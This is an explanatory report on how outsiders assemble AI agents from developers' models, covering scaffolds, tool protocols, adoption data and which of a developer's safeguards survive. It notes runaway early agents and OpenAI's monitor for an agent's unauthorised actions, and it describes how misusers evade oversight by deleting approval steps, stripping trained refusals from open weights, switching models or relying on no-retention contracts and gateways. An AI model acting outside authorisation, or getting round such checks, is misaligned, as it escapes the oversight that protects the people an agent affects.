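# AI agents built by outsiders: what happens when anyone can turn a model into an agent

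## What does it take to turn a model into an agent?

An AI agent is a computer program in which an AI model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. The model is nearly always a large language model, a program that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on vast amounts of text and that responds to text with more text. A language model cannot send a message or edit a file on its own. It needs ordinary software to pass it a goal, offer it a set of tools and carry out the actions it selects.

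Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but far more people can write or download the software that turns one into an agent. The two main parties are therefore the model developer, which trained the model, and the builder, a person or organisation that assembles an agent from a model it did not train. Developers test their models and set terms for their use. Builders, who range from insurance companies to fraudsters, decide what a particular agent is for and what it may access.

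### From answering to acting

If you ask a chatbot how to book a meeting room, it gives you instructions and you still have to book the room yourself. An agent with access to the booking system makes the booking. Both may run on the same model, but a chatbot displays the model's output, while an agent's software checks it for requests to use a tool, runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model.

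A program that connects a model to tools is not necessarily an agent. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance, such as having the model draft an advertisement and then translate it. In an agent, the model's output determines which step comes next and how many steps there will be. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction, counting a system as an agent only if it repeats a cycle of planning, acting and observing the outcome.

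The software around the model is the scaffold. It holds the instructions, runs the cycle, connects the tools and checks permissions. (Reid and colleagues split it in two, a "harness" that runs the cycle and a "scaffold" of added tools, so the words need some care across sources.) Its core is short enough to print:

```
history = [instructions, goal]

repeat at most max_steps times:
    output = model(history, tools)
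    add output to history
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output              # the model has finished
    for each tool call in output:
        if permitted(call):
            result = run(call)
        else:
            result = "refused"
        add result to history

return "step limit reached"
```

A tool call is structured text, written by the model, that names a tool and gives its inputs. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The line `run(call)` is part of the scaffold, which is usually code on the builder's own machine. However, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers and leaves the rest to the builder's application.

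Suppose a builder gives this loop the goal of booking the small meeting room for two hours next week. The loop has two tools, one that reads the bookings for a given day and one that creates a booking. The permission check lets the first run freely and pauses for a person's approval before the second. The step limit is ten.

On the first pass, the model outputs a call to read Monday's bookings. The scaffold runs it and adds the result, a full day, to the history. On the second pass, the same steps for Tuesday show a gap from two to four. On the third, the model outputs a call to book that gap. The scaffold stops, shows the request to a person, gets approval and passes it to the booking system, which returns an error because a colleague took the slot a minute earlier. Nobody wrote a rule for this case, but the error is now in the history, and on the fourth pass the model outputs a call for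 Wednesday's bookings, which show the room free from ten to twelve. The fifth pass books it, again with approval. On the sixth, the model outputs a sentence with the day and time and no tool call, so the loop ends.

The builder sets the agent's goal, permissions and stopping rule in the scaffold. The goal is the simplest of the three. The builder writes the instructions and either fixes the task or lets the user choose it.

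An agent's permissions depend on the list of tools the model can call, the check that can reject a call, and the limits of the account each tool uses. The account is easy to overlook, but if the booking tool logs in as an administrator, the agent may be able to cancel everyone's meetings. Some tools also allow far more than others. Anthropic defines one named `bash` that passes commands to the computer's operating system, so that one tool covers nearly everything the user's account on that computer can do.

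The stopping rule normally ends a run when the model gives an answer without calling a tool, and the builder can limit the number of turns in case that doesn't happen. In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's kit for building agents, the program raises an error when a run exceeds that limit. Schluntz and Zhang recommend a similar limit, along with checkpoints where the agent pauses for human input.

Caps and checkpoints take some effort to add. Anthropic offers builders a ready-made helper that runs the whole loop, but its *Tool runner (SDK)* advises anyone who wants human approval or custom logging to write the loop by hand. So in that kit, at least, the easiest agent to build is one that acts without human approval, which is fine for a task like looking up the weather.

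### What the builder does not have to make

A builder needs a model, a loop and some tools, and can now get all of them ready-made.

One way to get the model is through an API, which lets the builder's program send requests to a model on someone else's servers and pay by the amount of text. The basic version keeps no memory between requests, so the program resends the whole conversation each time. An agent in a tutorial by Deno, a company that makes software for running JavaScript, compares the weather in Tokyo and Oslo using only a small table of cities, a list of messages and a loop that calls Anthropic's Claude until Claude stops requesting tools. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*, from late 2025, reports more than 1.1 million public code repositories that import a kit for calling language models, up 178% in a year. Many of those will be chatbots or abandoned experiments, but they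 all already have the hard part of an agent, which is access to a model.

The other way is to download the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the model and train it further. Free programs such as Ollama and vLLM run the model. Both accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so moving an agent from a paid model to a downloaded one can take little more than changing an address in a settings file. If the scaffold also runs on the builder's machine, the result is a local agent, and no outside company handles the model's requests.

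Frameworks supply the loop through reusable code that calls the model, defines the tools and interprets the tool calls. Schluntz and Zhang advise builders to start without one, because many designs take only a few lines of code on top of the API. They also object that a framework's extra layers hide the underlying prompts and responses, and they say wrong assumptions about the hidden code are a common source of customer error. Anthropic sells API access and has an interest in making agents sound easy to build without a framework, but Deno's tutorial supports the claim. The builder still sets the goal, the permissions and the stopping rule when using a framework, but one who installs it and changes nothing may not know what they are.

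Tools remained the awkward part longest because every connection between an AI application and an outside system needed its own code. Ten applications and twenty systems could need two hundred connectors. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, reduces that to thirty components, with one client for each application and one server for each system. A server is a small program that presents a system's data and functions in a standard form, and any client can work with any server. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* came with finished servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems, so builders could connect agents to them without writing connectors.

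The client runs inside the scaffold. It fetches the server's list of tools, with each tool's description and expected inputs, and the scaffold passes the list to the model. When the model outputs a tool call, the client sends it to the server and returns the result. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' announcement of the protocol's July 2026 version, gives an example message that contains little beyond the instruction to call a tool, the tool's name (`search`) and its input ("otters").

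That version also lets a server interrupt a call to request something, such as confirmation before it deletes data. A tool's owner can use this to require a check that the builder left out. I would not rely on it heavily, because the reply comes through the client, which the builder controls and could program to approve every request.

The Model Context Protocol has spread quickly. Anthropic handed it to a new foundation under the non-profit Linux Foundation. The announcement, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), reported more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the protocol's Python and TypeScript kits. By July 2026 the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads, though across four languages. Downloads overstate the number of builders, since automated systems fetch the same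 package repeatedly. The change of ownership probably matters more for outsiders, because OpenAI co-founded the new foundation, ChatGPT and Gemini both support the protocol, and no single model developer can now withdraw it.

### From Auto-GPT to agent SDKs

Outsiders built the first agents that the public heard about. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and on 30 March Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small company in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT, free code that ran GPT-4 in a loop. Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle investor, wrote a program that a friend named BabyAGI. He told Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, that he was not primarily a software developer and was new to GitHub, the site where programmers share code. His first version only produced text, but others, including a team from the framework LangChain, soon wrote versions that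 acted on the internet.

These agents worked badly. Auto-GPT tended to repeat the same subtask endlessly, and each repetition cost money. GPT-4 accepted about 8,000 tokens per call (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word) at three cents per thousand, so a call at that limit cost about 24 cents before any output. An agent stuck making two such calls a minute would have cost its owner nearly $29 an hour. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk, but that it was easy to imagine such systems becoming hard to control. Nathan Benaich, an investor, expected that agents might one day run on free, open models as capable as GPT-4, which would give owners one less reason to switch off a runaway agent.

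In June 2023 OpenAI built tool calling into its models. Until then a scaffold had to tell the model in plain words to write its commands in a fixed format, and the scaffold broke when the model strayed from that format. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced models that OpenAI had trained to recognise when a request needed one of the tools a builder had described, and to write the call correctly. A request to email Anya about coffee became a call to `send_email` with the address and text filled in. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that text from an untrusted tool could carry instructions that led the model into unintended actions. It advised but did not require builders to use trusted sources and to have the user confirm before the program sent an email, posted online or bought anything.

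The Model Context Protocol followed in late 2024, and in 2025 coding agents became the first kind that large numbers of people used for daily work. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025), a programmer's account of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, calls them a step change because they run the code they write and correct the errors. Model developers then offered outsiders the underlying software as agent SDKs, which are frameworks for building agents on the developer's own models. Anthropic's SDK puts the loop from Claude Code inside the builder's program and lets the builder set tools, permissions and cost limits (Anthropic, *How the agent loop works*). Much of the agent is still Anthropic's code, which may give Anthropic some control over what outsiders build.

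Much of these agents' skill comes from the model. Reid and colleagues attribute it to targeted work by the companies that train the models, particularly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model attempts a task many times, a program checks whether each attempt succeeded, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The method suits programming because tests quickly show whether code works. Reid and colleagues list law and long-range planning among the areas where agents still struggle most, because those areas lack such tests.

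Auto-GPT's code had to make up for the lack of that training. It prompted GPT-4 to split the goal into subtasks, and it kept notes in an outside database because the model could take in only about 6,000 words at once. A builder in 2026 can leave most of this to the model. Scaffolds still matter, and Schluntz and Zhang report spending more time on one coding agent's tools than on its overall prompt. Their model kept getting file locations wrong after the agent had moved to another folder, until they changed the tool to require the full path every time. But outsiders now do a smaller share of the work, and an agent's capability depends mostly on which model its builder can get. What the agent is allowed to do still depends on the builder as much as it did in 2023.

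### Four builders

The same parts go together in very different ways. The four builders below are composites, though each stands for a common kind.

| Builder | Where the model runs | Where the loop runs | Limits in the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with a local agent | Home computer, from downloaded weights | Home computer | Whatever access the hobbyist grants |
| Start-up on a developer's API | Model developer's servers | Start-up's servers | Tool list and refund cap in the start-up's code |
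| Company on a hosted platform | Servers that the platform provider manages | Platform provider's servers | Settings the company picks from the platform's menu |
| Criminal with an open-source framework | Wherever it is cheapest that week | The criminal's own or rented machines | Only those the criminal keeps |

The hobbyist wants help with email and appointments, and runs a downloaded model under OpenClaw, a free agent program for personal use. Reid and colleagues point out that such consumers approve their own use. In a firm, a risk or compliance department would have to clear an agent that reads the whole mailbox, but the hobbyist clicks through the set-up at home in an evening.

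The start-up sells customer-support agents to online shops. Its scaffold looks up orders and issues refunds, and the scaffold's code rejects any refund above fifty dollars, whatever the model outputs. Most of the agent start-ups that Reid and colleagues know of sell similarly narrow products. The start-up builds the agent, but each shop is a deployer, meaning that it puts the agent to work under its own authority. A shop's owner may never see the agent's instructions.

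An insurer's claims department wants to turn scanned documents into database entries. An employee without programming experience sets up an agent on a hosted platform, which runs the agent's loop, tools and logs on the provider's servers, so the insurer doesn't have to write the loop. The employee fills in the instructions, connects the document store and chooses which steps need a colleague's approval. Microsoft's Copilot Studio is one such platform.

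The criminal wants money from strangers and uses the same loop as the insurer, with a different goal in the first line. They take a free framework, delete the approval step and connect it to whichever model costs least, which might be a paid API one month and open weights on a rented server the next. As early as April 2023, Kahn warned that agents able to write and run code could be used for fraud and cyberattacks.

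## Who builds agents now, and on whose models?

There is no count of the agents now running or of the people who have built one. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, cite a directory of more than 600 agent products and a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. They warn that industry estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. Their own study covers far fewer agents but in much more detail.

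### Thirty products in detail

The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept 30. Each product had to make at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change things on a computer and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to be prominent, as shown by measures such as 10,000 web searches, 20,000 stars on GitHub (a star is a user's bookmark for a project) or a parent company worth at least $1 billion. It had to be publicly sold or released, usable without programming and general-purpose.

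Twelve of the 30 are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five are agents that operate a web browser, such as Perplexity's Comet. The other thirteen are platforms where businesses build their own agents, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The insurer in the previous section used this kind of service.

For each product, the team filled in 45 fields, from the underlying model to the means of stopping a run. They used only information public by 31 December 2025 and ran no tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

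Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese companies run their own models. Almost all the other products rely mainly on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Nine products let customers choose among model providers, which makes customers less dependent on any one provider, though their options are mostly the same three models.

The scaffolds are nearly as closed as the models. Twenty-three of the 30 products are fully closed, and the other seven, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, publish their framework or scaffold code. An open scaffold can still run on a closed model. Anyone can read and change Gemini CLI's code, for example, but Google does not publish Gemini's weights. Twenty of the 30 products support the Model Context Protocol.

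The companies publish much less about safety. Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in those fields across the 30 products. The gaps are largest among the business platforms, at 66% of entries, and smallest among the chat applications, at 44%. A blank entry does not prove that a safeguard is missing, since a company may test its agent without publishing the results, but customers can't use unpublished results to compare products.

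Only four products (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) have a system card, a published account of safety tests, that covers the agent as well as the model inside it. All four belong to companies that train their own models, so no product that outsiders built on someone else's model has such a card. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* puts 13 of the 30 products at frontier levels of autonomy, so nine highly autonomous products have no published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

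Consumer products tend to come with some limits already in place. Builder platforms, such as Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, mostly offer guardrails as optional modules that the customer has to switch on. Seven of the thirteen business platforms describe ways to set up guardrails but no sandbox, a sealed-off environment that contains the damage if an agent goes wrong.

Customers of HubSpot's Breeze, for example, build an agent by filling in the blanks of a prewritten prompt and deciding which actions need approval. Approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically, such as when a database record changes, can run in the background without it. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use Breeze, and customers cannot inspect the model, which comes from OpenAI. Staufer and colleagues call the resulting agent a joint product that neither party fully controls.

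### The agents outside the Index

Staufer and colleagues' inclusion criteria excluded most of what this section covers. They left out development frameworks, because those need programming, as well as agents for a single field such as law, tools that companies use only internally, and anything too small to pass the prominence test. They acknowledge that smaller agents may differ from the ones they studied.

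None of the four agents in the previous section would have an entry in the Index. The start-up's refund agent does one narrow job, and the hobbyist's and the criminal's agents are private. The insurer's platform could qualify, but the claims agent its employee built on it would not. The Index is therefore a good guide to what a business can buy, but it covers little of what people build for themselves.

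Other figures partly answer this question, but each measures something different. Stars and downloads are the easiest to find and the least useful. People can star a project without ever running its code, and download counts, like those for the Model Context Protocol, include automated downloads.

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* measures actual use more closely, with data from more than a thousand customers of the company's software-monitoring service. The share of organisations using an agent framework rose from just over 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% at the start of 2026, with similar growth in start-ups and large enterprises. Datadog searched customers' monitored services for any of 35 frameworks, including LangChain, CrewAI and OpenAI's own kit. A match shows that the framework is part of a live service, but not that the service runs an agent, since a program can use LangChain for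 a fixed sequence of steps. The method also misses teams that write their own loop, as Schluntz and Zhang advise, and Datadog notes that its customers lean towards cloud services more than firms in general.

The figure in LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* is much higher. Of 1,340 people who answered its survey in late 2025, 57% reported agents in production, meaning in real use, up from 51% a year earlier. But LangChain makes one of the main frameworks, the survey was open to anyone, and 63% of respondents worked in technology. People with no interest in agents had little reason to respond. Some respondents may also have counted agents they bought, since the ones they most often named in daily use were coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. Academic evidence is thinner. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which describes itself as the first large-scale systematic study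 of agents in production, draws on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews. It selected teams with successful systems, which is a sensible way to learn how agents get built, but not how common they are.

These sources indicate that agent-building has spread well beyond the companies that train models. The number of firms doing it roughly doubled in a year, at least among Datadog's customers, but nobody has a credible total.

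### How much runs on open weights

LangChain's and Datadog's figures on model choice fit the Index fairly well. More than two-thirds of the organisations in LangChain's survey used GPT models. The number of Datadog customers using OpenAI more than doubled in a year, but Google and Anthropic grew faster, and OpenAI's share fell from 75% to 63%. Over 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data use three or more models.

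It is harder to tell how many builders have moved to models with open weights. Vercel and OpenRouter have useful records because they run gateways, services that take a builder's requests in one format and forward them to whichever model the builder names. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers its gateway's traffic through July 2026, and its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers the month before. Tunguz, a technology investor, analyzes OpenRouter's public data in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey, run with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications.

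| What the figure counts | Open-weight share |
|---|---|
| Developers who use at least one open model (SlashData, May 2026) | 79% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, among models identified as open or closed (Tunguz, 2026) | 69% |
| Developers who run an open model in production (calculated from SlashData, May 2026) | about 40% |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway (Vercel, July 2026) | 36% |
| Enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway with an open model in production (Vercel, June 2026) | about 12% |
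| Spending on Vercel's gateway (Vercel, July 2026) | 8.6% |

The open-weight share ranges from a twelfth to four-fifths, depending on what one counts. Token counts overstate the importance of open models, which are cheap and which builders use for bulk work. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, the model with the most tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, cost about a sixteenth of the average price per token. Spending understates their importance. An agent that sent half its tokens to a closed model and half to an open one at a tenth of the price per token would spend only about 9% of its bill on the open model.

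Gateways also attract builders who like to switch models. A company with a direct contract with OpenAI or Anthropic may never use one. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* cautions against treating Vercel's numbers as market share, and Tunguz says open models are still a fraction of all use. Not all gateway traffic comes from agents, either. OpenRouter's *State of AI*, a study of 100 trillion tokens, found that creative roleplay was unexpectedly popular, and people mostly do that by chatting. Agents accounted for 59% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in the company's first report, in May 2026.

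It is much clearer that builders are using open-weight models more than it is how much they use them. Open-weight models had 11% of Vercel's tokens in April 2026, 29% in June and 36% in July. That count is conservative because it covers only four companies that serve their own open models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai). Their share of spending stayed under 4% until June and then more than doubled in a month. Nearly all of the increase went to two new models designed for long agent runs, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Builders paid more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token for them, so low cost can't be the whole explanation. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, gives a matching account, though he has an interest in builders switching models. Dataconomy quotes him as saying that Chinese open-weight models are "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows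 run by U.S. firms."

### Many builders, few models

Because many builders rely on a few models, people who want to make agents safer may be able to concentrate on a handful of companies. Staufer and colleagues argue similarly that if almost every product relies on three model families, evaluators can focus on those three. This dependence also means that an outage, a price rise or a safety flaw in one family could affect many products at once.

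This control was tested in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later a US export-control directive forced it to suspend access, which it restored on 1 July. One order to one company cut off every builder who had begun to use the model. The order had much less control over the builders themselves, who could switch to another model, a change Vercel describes as a one-line edit on its gateway. When Fable 5 came back, its daily volume on the gateway returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it.

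The other reading is that open weights are weakening even that control. The rise of open models on the gateways supports this. Their share of Vercel's tokens more than tripled between April and July, after the Index's data ended in December 2025, which makes the Index weaker evidence. LangChain's survey is just as old. Repeating either study today might produce a longer list of models.

But a builder who calls DeepSeek's model through DeepSeek's own API still relies on a company that can log requests, refuse them or close the account. All of the open-weight tokens in Vercel's 36% went to companies with that power. For these builders, control has passed from three American companies to a larger group that includes several Chinese ones, but it is weaker because the weights are public. If DeepSeek closes a builder's account, the builder can rent the same model from another host or download it,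 which isn't possible with Claude.

Fewer builders seem to run the model themselves. A third of the organisations in LangChain's survey were investing in the equipment and skills to do so. SlashData found that 51% of developers who use open models have one in production, compared with 63% for closed models, and that the main obstacles were deployment, scaling, maintenance and infrastructure costs. Few developers blamed model quality. Money does not seem to remove these obstacles, since large enterprises were barely more likely than small firms to get an open model into production. *Open Source and the Future of AI* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026) reports that participants at a Linux Foundation forum in February 2026 also assumed that most users will not host their own agents.

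Commercial agents doing work where mistakes have serious consequences still seem to run mostly on models from a few large American developers. Four of these developers took 89% of spending on Vercel's gateway in July, and Anthropic alone took more than 80% of spending on coding agents. Their lead is shrinking, though. The four developers' share of all spending fell below 93% for the first time in seven months, and DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the coding tokens in July.

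Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, argues that the software around a model now matters more than the model itself, and that changing this software can affect performance more than changing the model. If so, a safeguard inside three model families would cover less of what determines an agent's behaviour than the Index suggests. But Mozilla's evidence concerns performance, and software that makes an agent better at its task doesn't necessarily remove the limits built into its model.

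The averages may matter little for misuse. A developer's ability to enforce its rules hardly matters for an online shoe shop, which has no reason to avoid them, but a fraudster does and needs only one model that works. Open-weight models could account for a much larger share of criminal agents than of commercial ones without these figures showing it, because someone who runs a downloaded model on a rented server sends nothing through a gateway and is unlikely to answer a survey.

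## Which of a developer's safeguards still apply when an outsider builds the agent?

Model developers guard against misuse in three places. Training puts some safeguards into the model's weights. Others, such as filters, logs and account bans, belong to the service that runs the model. The scaffold holds the rest, such as permission checks and approval steps. A builder who uses a closed model over an API can't remove the safeguards in the weights or the service, but decides almost everything in the scaffold. An insurer's agent and a fraudster's can therefore run on the same model, behind the same filters, but have very different controls in their scaffolds.

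### Weights, service and scaffold

Safeguards trained into a model's weights affect how it responds wherever it is used, whether in the developer's own chatbot or a start-up's agent. Developers train models to decline requests for malicious software, for example, and OpenAI also trains its models to stay within the limits of a task. A downloaded model comes with this training too, although whoever holds the weights can remove it with further training.

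Safeguards in the service run on the provider's machines, where the builder can't change them. The main one is the classifier, a separate AI system that looks for signs of misuse and can stop the model from responding. The provider also keeps logs, writes usage policies, checks some customers' identities, closes accounts and reserves certain capabilities for customers it has vetted.

Anthropic has sold one model in two versions that differ only in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier detects such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Mythos 5 has the same weights, but a small group of cyber defenders and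 infrastructure providers received it without the cyber classifiers. Anthropic warned that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards, so the company evidently doesn't consider trained refusals enough for a model this capable.

These classifiers can trigger partway through a job done by an outsider's agent, so that a weaker model handles one step and Fable handles the next. Anthropic expected such fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

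Safeguards in the scaffold vary most. Staufer and colleagues found that three command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, while four browser agents pause only at high-risk steps such as payments. Of the 30 products they studied, nine documented a sandbox and 20 documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four products that act autonomously had no documented stop control. A builder who starts from the bare API gets none of these controls and has to write them.

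Approval steps mostly prevent accidents. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that approval steps do nothing against a malicious operator, who can approve every attack. A sandbox or a stop button also protects other people only if the person running the agent wants it to.

The service and the scaffold can also depend on each other. OpenAI runs a monitor that checks the reasoning and actions of GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, for unauthorised behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In an agent that someone else built on the API, the task stops, presumably because OpenAI has no screen there for asking the user.

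### Following one request

The start-up that sells customer-support agents to online shops is one example. A shopper writes that a forty-dollar lamp never arrived. The start-up's program sends the model its instructions, descriptions of the tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds, and the shopper's message. The model outputs a call to look up the order. The start-up's server runs the call, and the program sends everything again with the delivery record added. The model then outputs a call for the refund, and the program sends a last request with confirmation that the refund went through.

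By this point, the provider has received the instructions that define the agent, the list of things the agent could do, each action the model chose and each result that came back. If the instructions told the agent to pose as a bank, the provider could read that. The resending that makes agents expensive to run also gives the provider a fairly complete transcript.

But the provider never connects to the payment system or the start-up's server. The scaffold supplies each tool result as text, so the provider can't tell whether the refund went through. It also can't see the code that rejects refunds above fifty dollars, and an agent without that cap would have produced the same transcript.

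The builder's real purpose is also hidden. The instructions give a purpose, but the same request could come from a shop, a student testing a demonstration or a thief with stolen order numbers. This matters most in security work, where a test and a break-in can involve the same steps and differ only in whether the system's owner agreed.

The start-up may also send part of the task to another company's model. Most organisations in Datadog's data use several models, often for ordinary reasons such as sending easy steps to a cheap one. If the start-up uses one company's model to sort messages and another's to handle refunds, each provider sees only part of the task and may not know the other is involved.

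A single request often doesn't give a provider enough information to judge it, even when the provider sees all of it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the examples of state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which the company's classifiers can detect only by looking across many requests. OpenAI says it has improved how Astra's safeguards handle context from several conversations, and it applies wider monitoring to high-risk users. Both approaches need a record of the customer's earlier requests.

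### Resellers, gateways and contracts without logs

Many builders don't buy directly from the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their clouds, and Anthropic's Usage Policy and classifiers still apply there. But Anthropic may not hold the logs. For its most capable models, the retained data stays with Amazon when the customer uses Amazon Bedrock, and with Google when the customer uses Google's agent platform.

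The reseller also knows the customer better than the developer does. When OpenAI introduced a cyber model in April 2026, it said it has less direct visibility into the user, the environment and the purpose of a request on third-party platforms, according to Botcrawl. OpenAI warned that it might limit access to its more permissive models there.

If a gateway forwards many builders' requests under its own account, the developer's logs show one large customer, and the developer depends on the gateway to tell fraudulent builders from legitimate ones. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised resale and proxying of Claude, so it can cut off a gateway it has no agreement with, but the ban doesn't let it see the builders behind a gateway it has approved.

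Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy of their prompts or the model's answers. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later search past requests for patterns. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this arrangement, but it would also appeal to a spy trying to avoid detection.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention on every platform for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability, ending the option to go without it. Customers objected. Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps 30 days as the default but lets eligible customers go without retention for a limited time, for their own internal business applications. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates this change by describing it as a reversal within three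 months.

The longer-term plan is to monitor requests without the developer holding them. The Stack quotes Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, describing such a system: "Your data sits in infrastructure you own and control". OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, for its own no-retention customers. These systems could restore the detection of patterns, but they have to work on machines the customer controls. Relying on that is reasonable when the customer is a large bank that could lose its contract, but it would be unwise with an anonymous customer who signs up with a credit card.

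The table shows what remains on each route. The first three columns assume a closed model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Safeguard | Developer's own product | Agent SDK or framework over the API | Third-party gateway | Open weights on the builder's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Apply | Apply | Apply, but vary with the model chosen | Present at first, and the builder can remove them |
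| Real-time classifiers | Apply | Apply | Apply while the developer or its cloud partner serves the model | None unless the builder adds them |
| Logs and pattern detection | Usually apply | Apply unless the contract rules out retention | Each developer sees only the requests it receives | None |
| Usage policy | Binds the user | Binds the builder and the builder's users | Binds the same people, plus the gateway's own terms | Licence terms at most |
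| Account bans | Developer bans the user | Developer bans the builder | May need the gateway's help | Nothing to ban |
| Vetting for cyber capabilities | Applies | Applies, and often forbids use in products | Gateway can't pass the access on without permission | Doesn't apply |
| Permissions, approvals, sandbox, stop control | Developer sets the defaults | SDK may supply them, and the builder decides | Builder decides | Builder decides |

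### Rules that reach into the builder's office

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who sends input to its models, including companies that build on the API and the people who use their products. It makes builders responsible for the actions their agents take through tools, browsers and connected systems. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) adds that builders may not, for example, use agents to imitate legitimate websites, spam emergency services, manipulate online polls or enter someone else's account with stored credentials but without permission. Anthropic can warn customers it suspects of breaking the policy, slow down their accounts or close them.

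The policy's duties will affect most builders more than its prohibitions. The start-up has to tell shoppers that they are dealing with an AI, at least at the start of each chat or in the product interface. The insurer has no special duties for its agent, which copies scanned documents into a database. If the agent began to decide claims, a qualified person would have to review each decision first, though the agent could pay a claim in full without review where the law allows.

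Anthropic can hardly check any of this from its servers, because the insurer's reviewer works at the insurer and the notice to shoppers appears on the shop's website. For 21 of their 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users by default that they are dealing with an AI, and business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers. The duty may still be useful, because with it Anthropic has a reason to act on a complaint and an honest builder knows what to do. But the duty is much weaker than a classifier, which works whether or not the builder has read the policy.

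### Vetted access to cyber capabilities

Developers have started to ask who customers are before selling them the most dangerous capabilities. Early in 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model, OpenAI began a pilot that its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes as "identity and trust-based". The pilot is meant to give verified cyber defenders fewer refusals than the general public.

By June the scheme had three levels. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards for tasks such as reviewing and fixing code. Verified defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards for work such as analysing malicious software. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for attacking systems the customer owned or had permission to test, and required stronger checks. Applicants had to describe their organisation and the work they planned, and buying a contract didn't guarantee approval.

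Anthropic started with a much smaller group of about 40 organisations, which were getting Claude Mythos Preview in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists could apply for the November 2026 version through verification programmes, while the general public got Fable 5.2, which uses the same underlying model.

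Astra brought the two companies' approaches closer together. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. It delayed parts of the release to strengthen its safeguards. It then planned to offer Astra widely, but to give the advanced cyber capabilities first to "only a handful of partners" for testing (Fortune, 2026).

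Vetted access most restricts people who build agents for others. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access rules as of June, an approved company could use the models in its own security tools but not in anything its customers used. A company that also sold a product over the API had to keep a separate account for security work. Without these limits, one approved builder could pass the capability on to thousands of people OpenAI had never checked.

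Chosen partners are an exception. OpenAI invites some security companies to build its cyber models into their own products, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a similar plan. So a small start-up that wants to build a defensive agent on these models needs a partnership as well as an API key.

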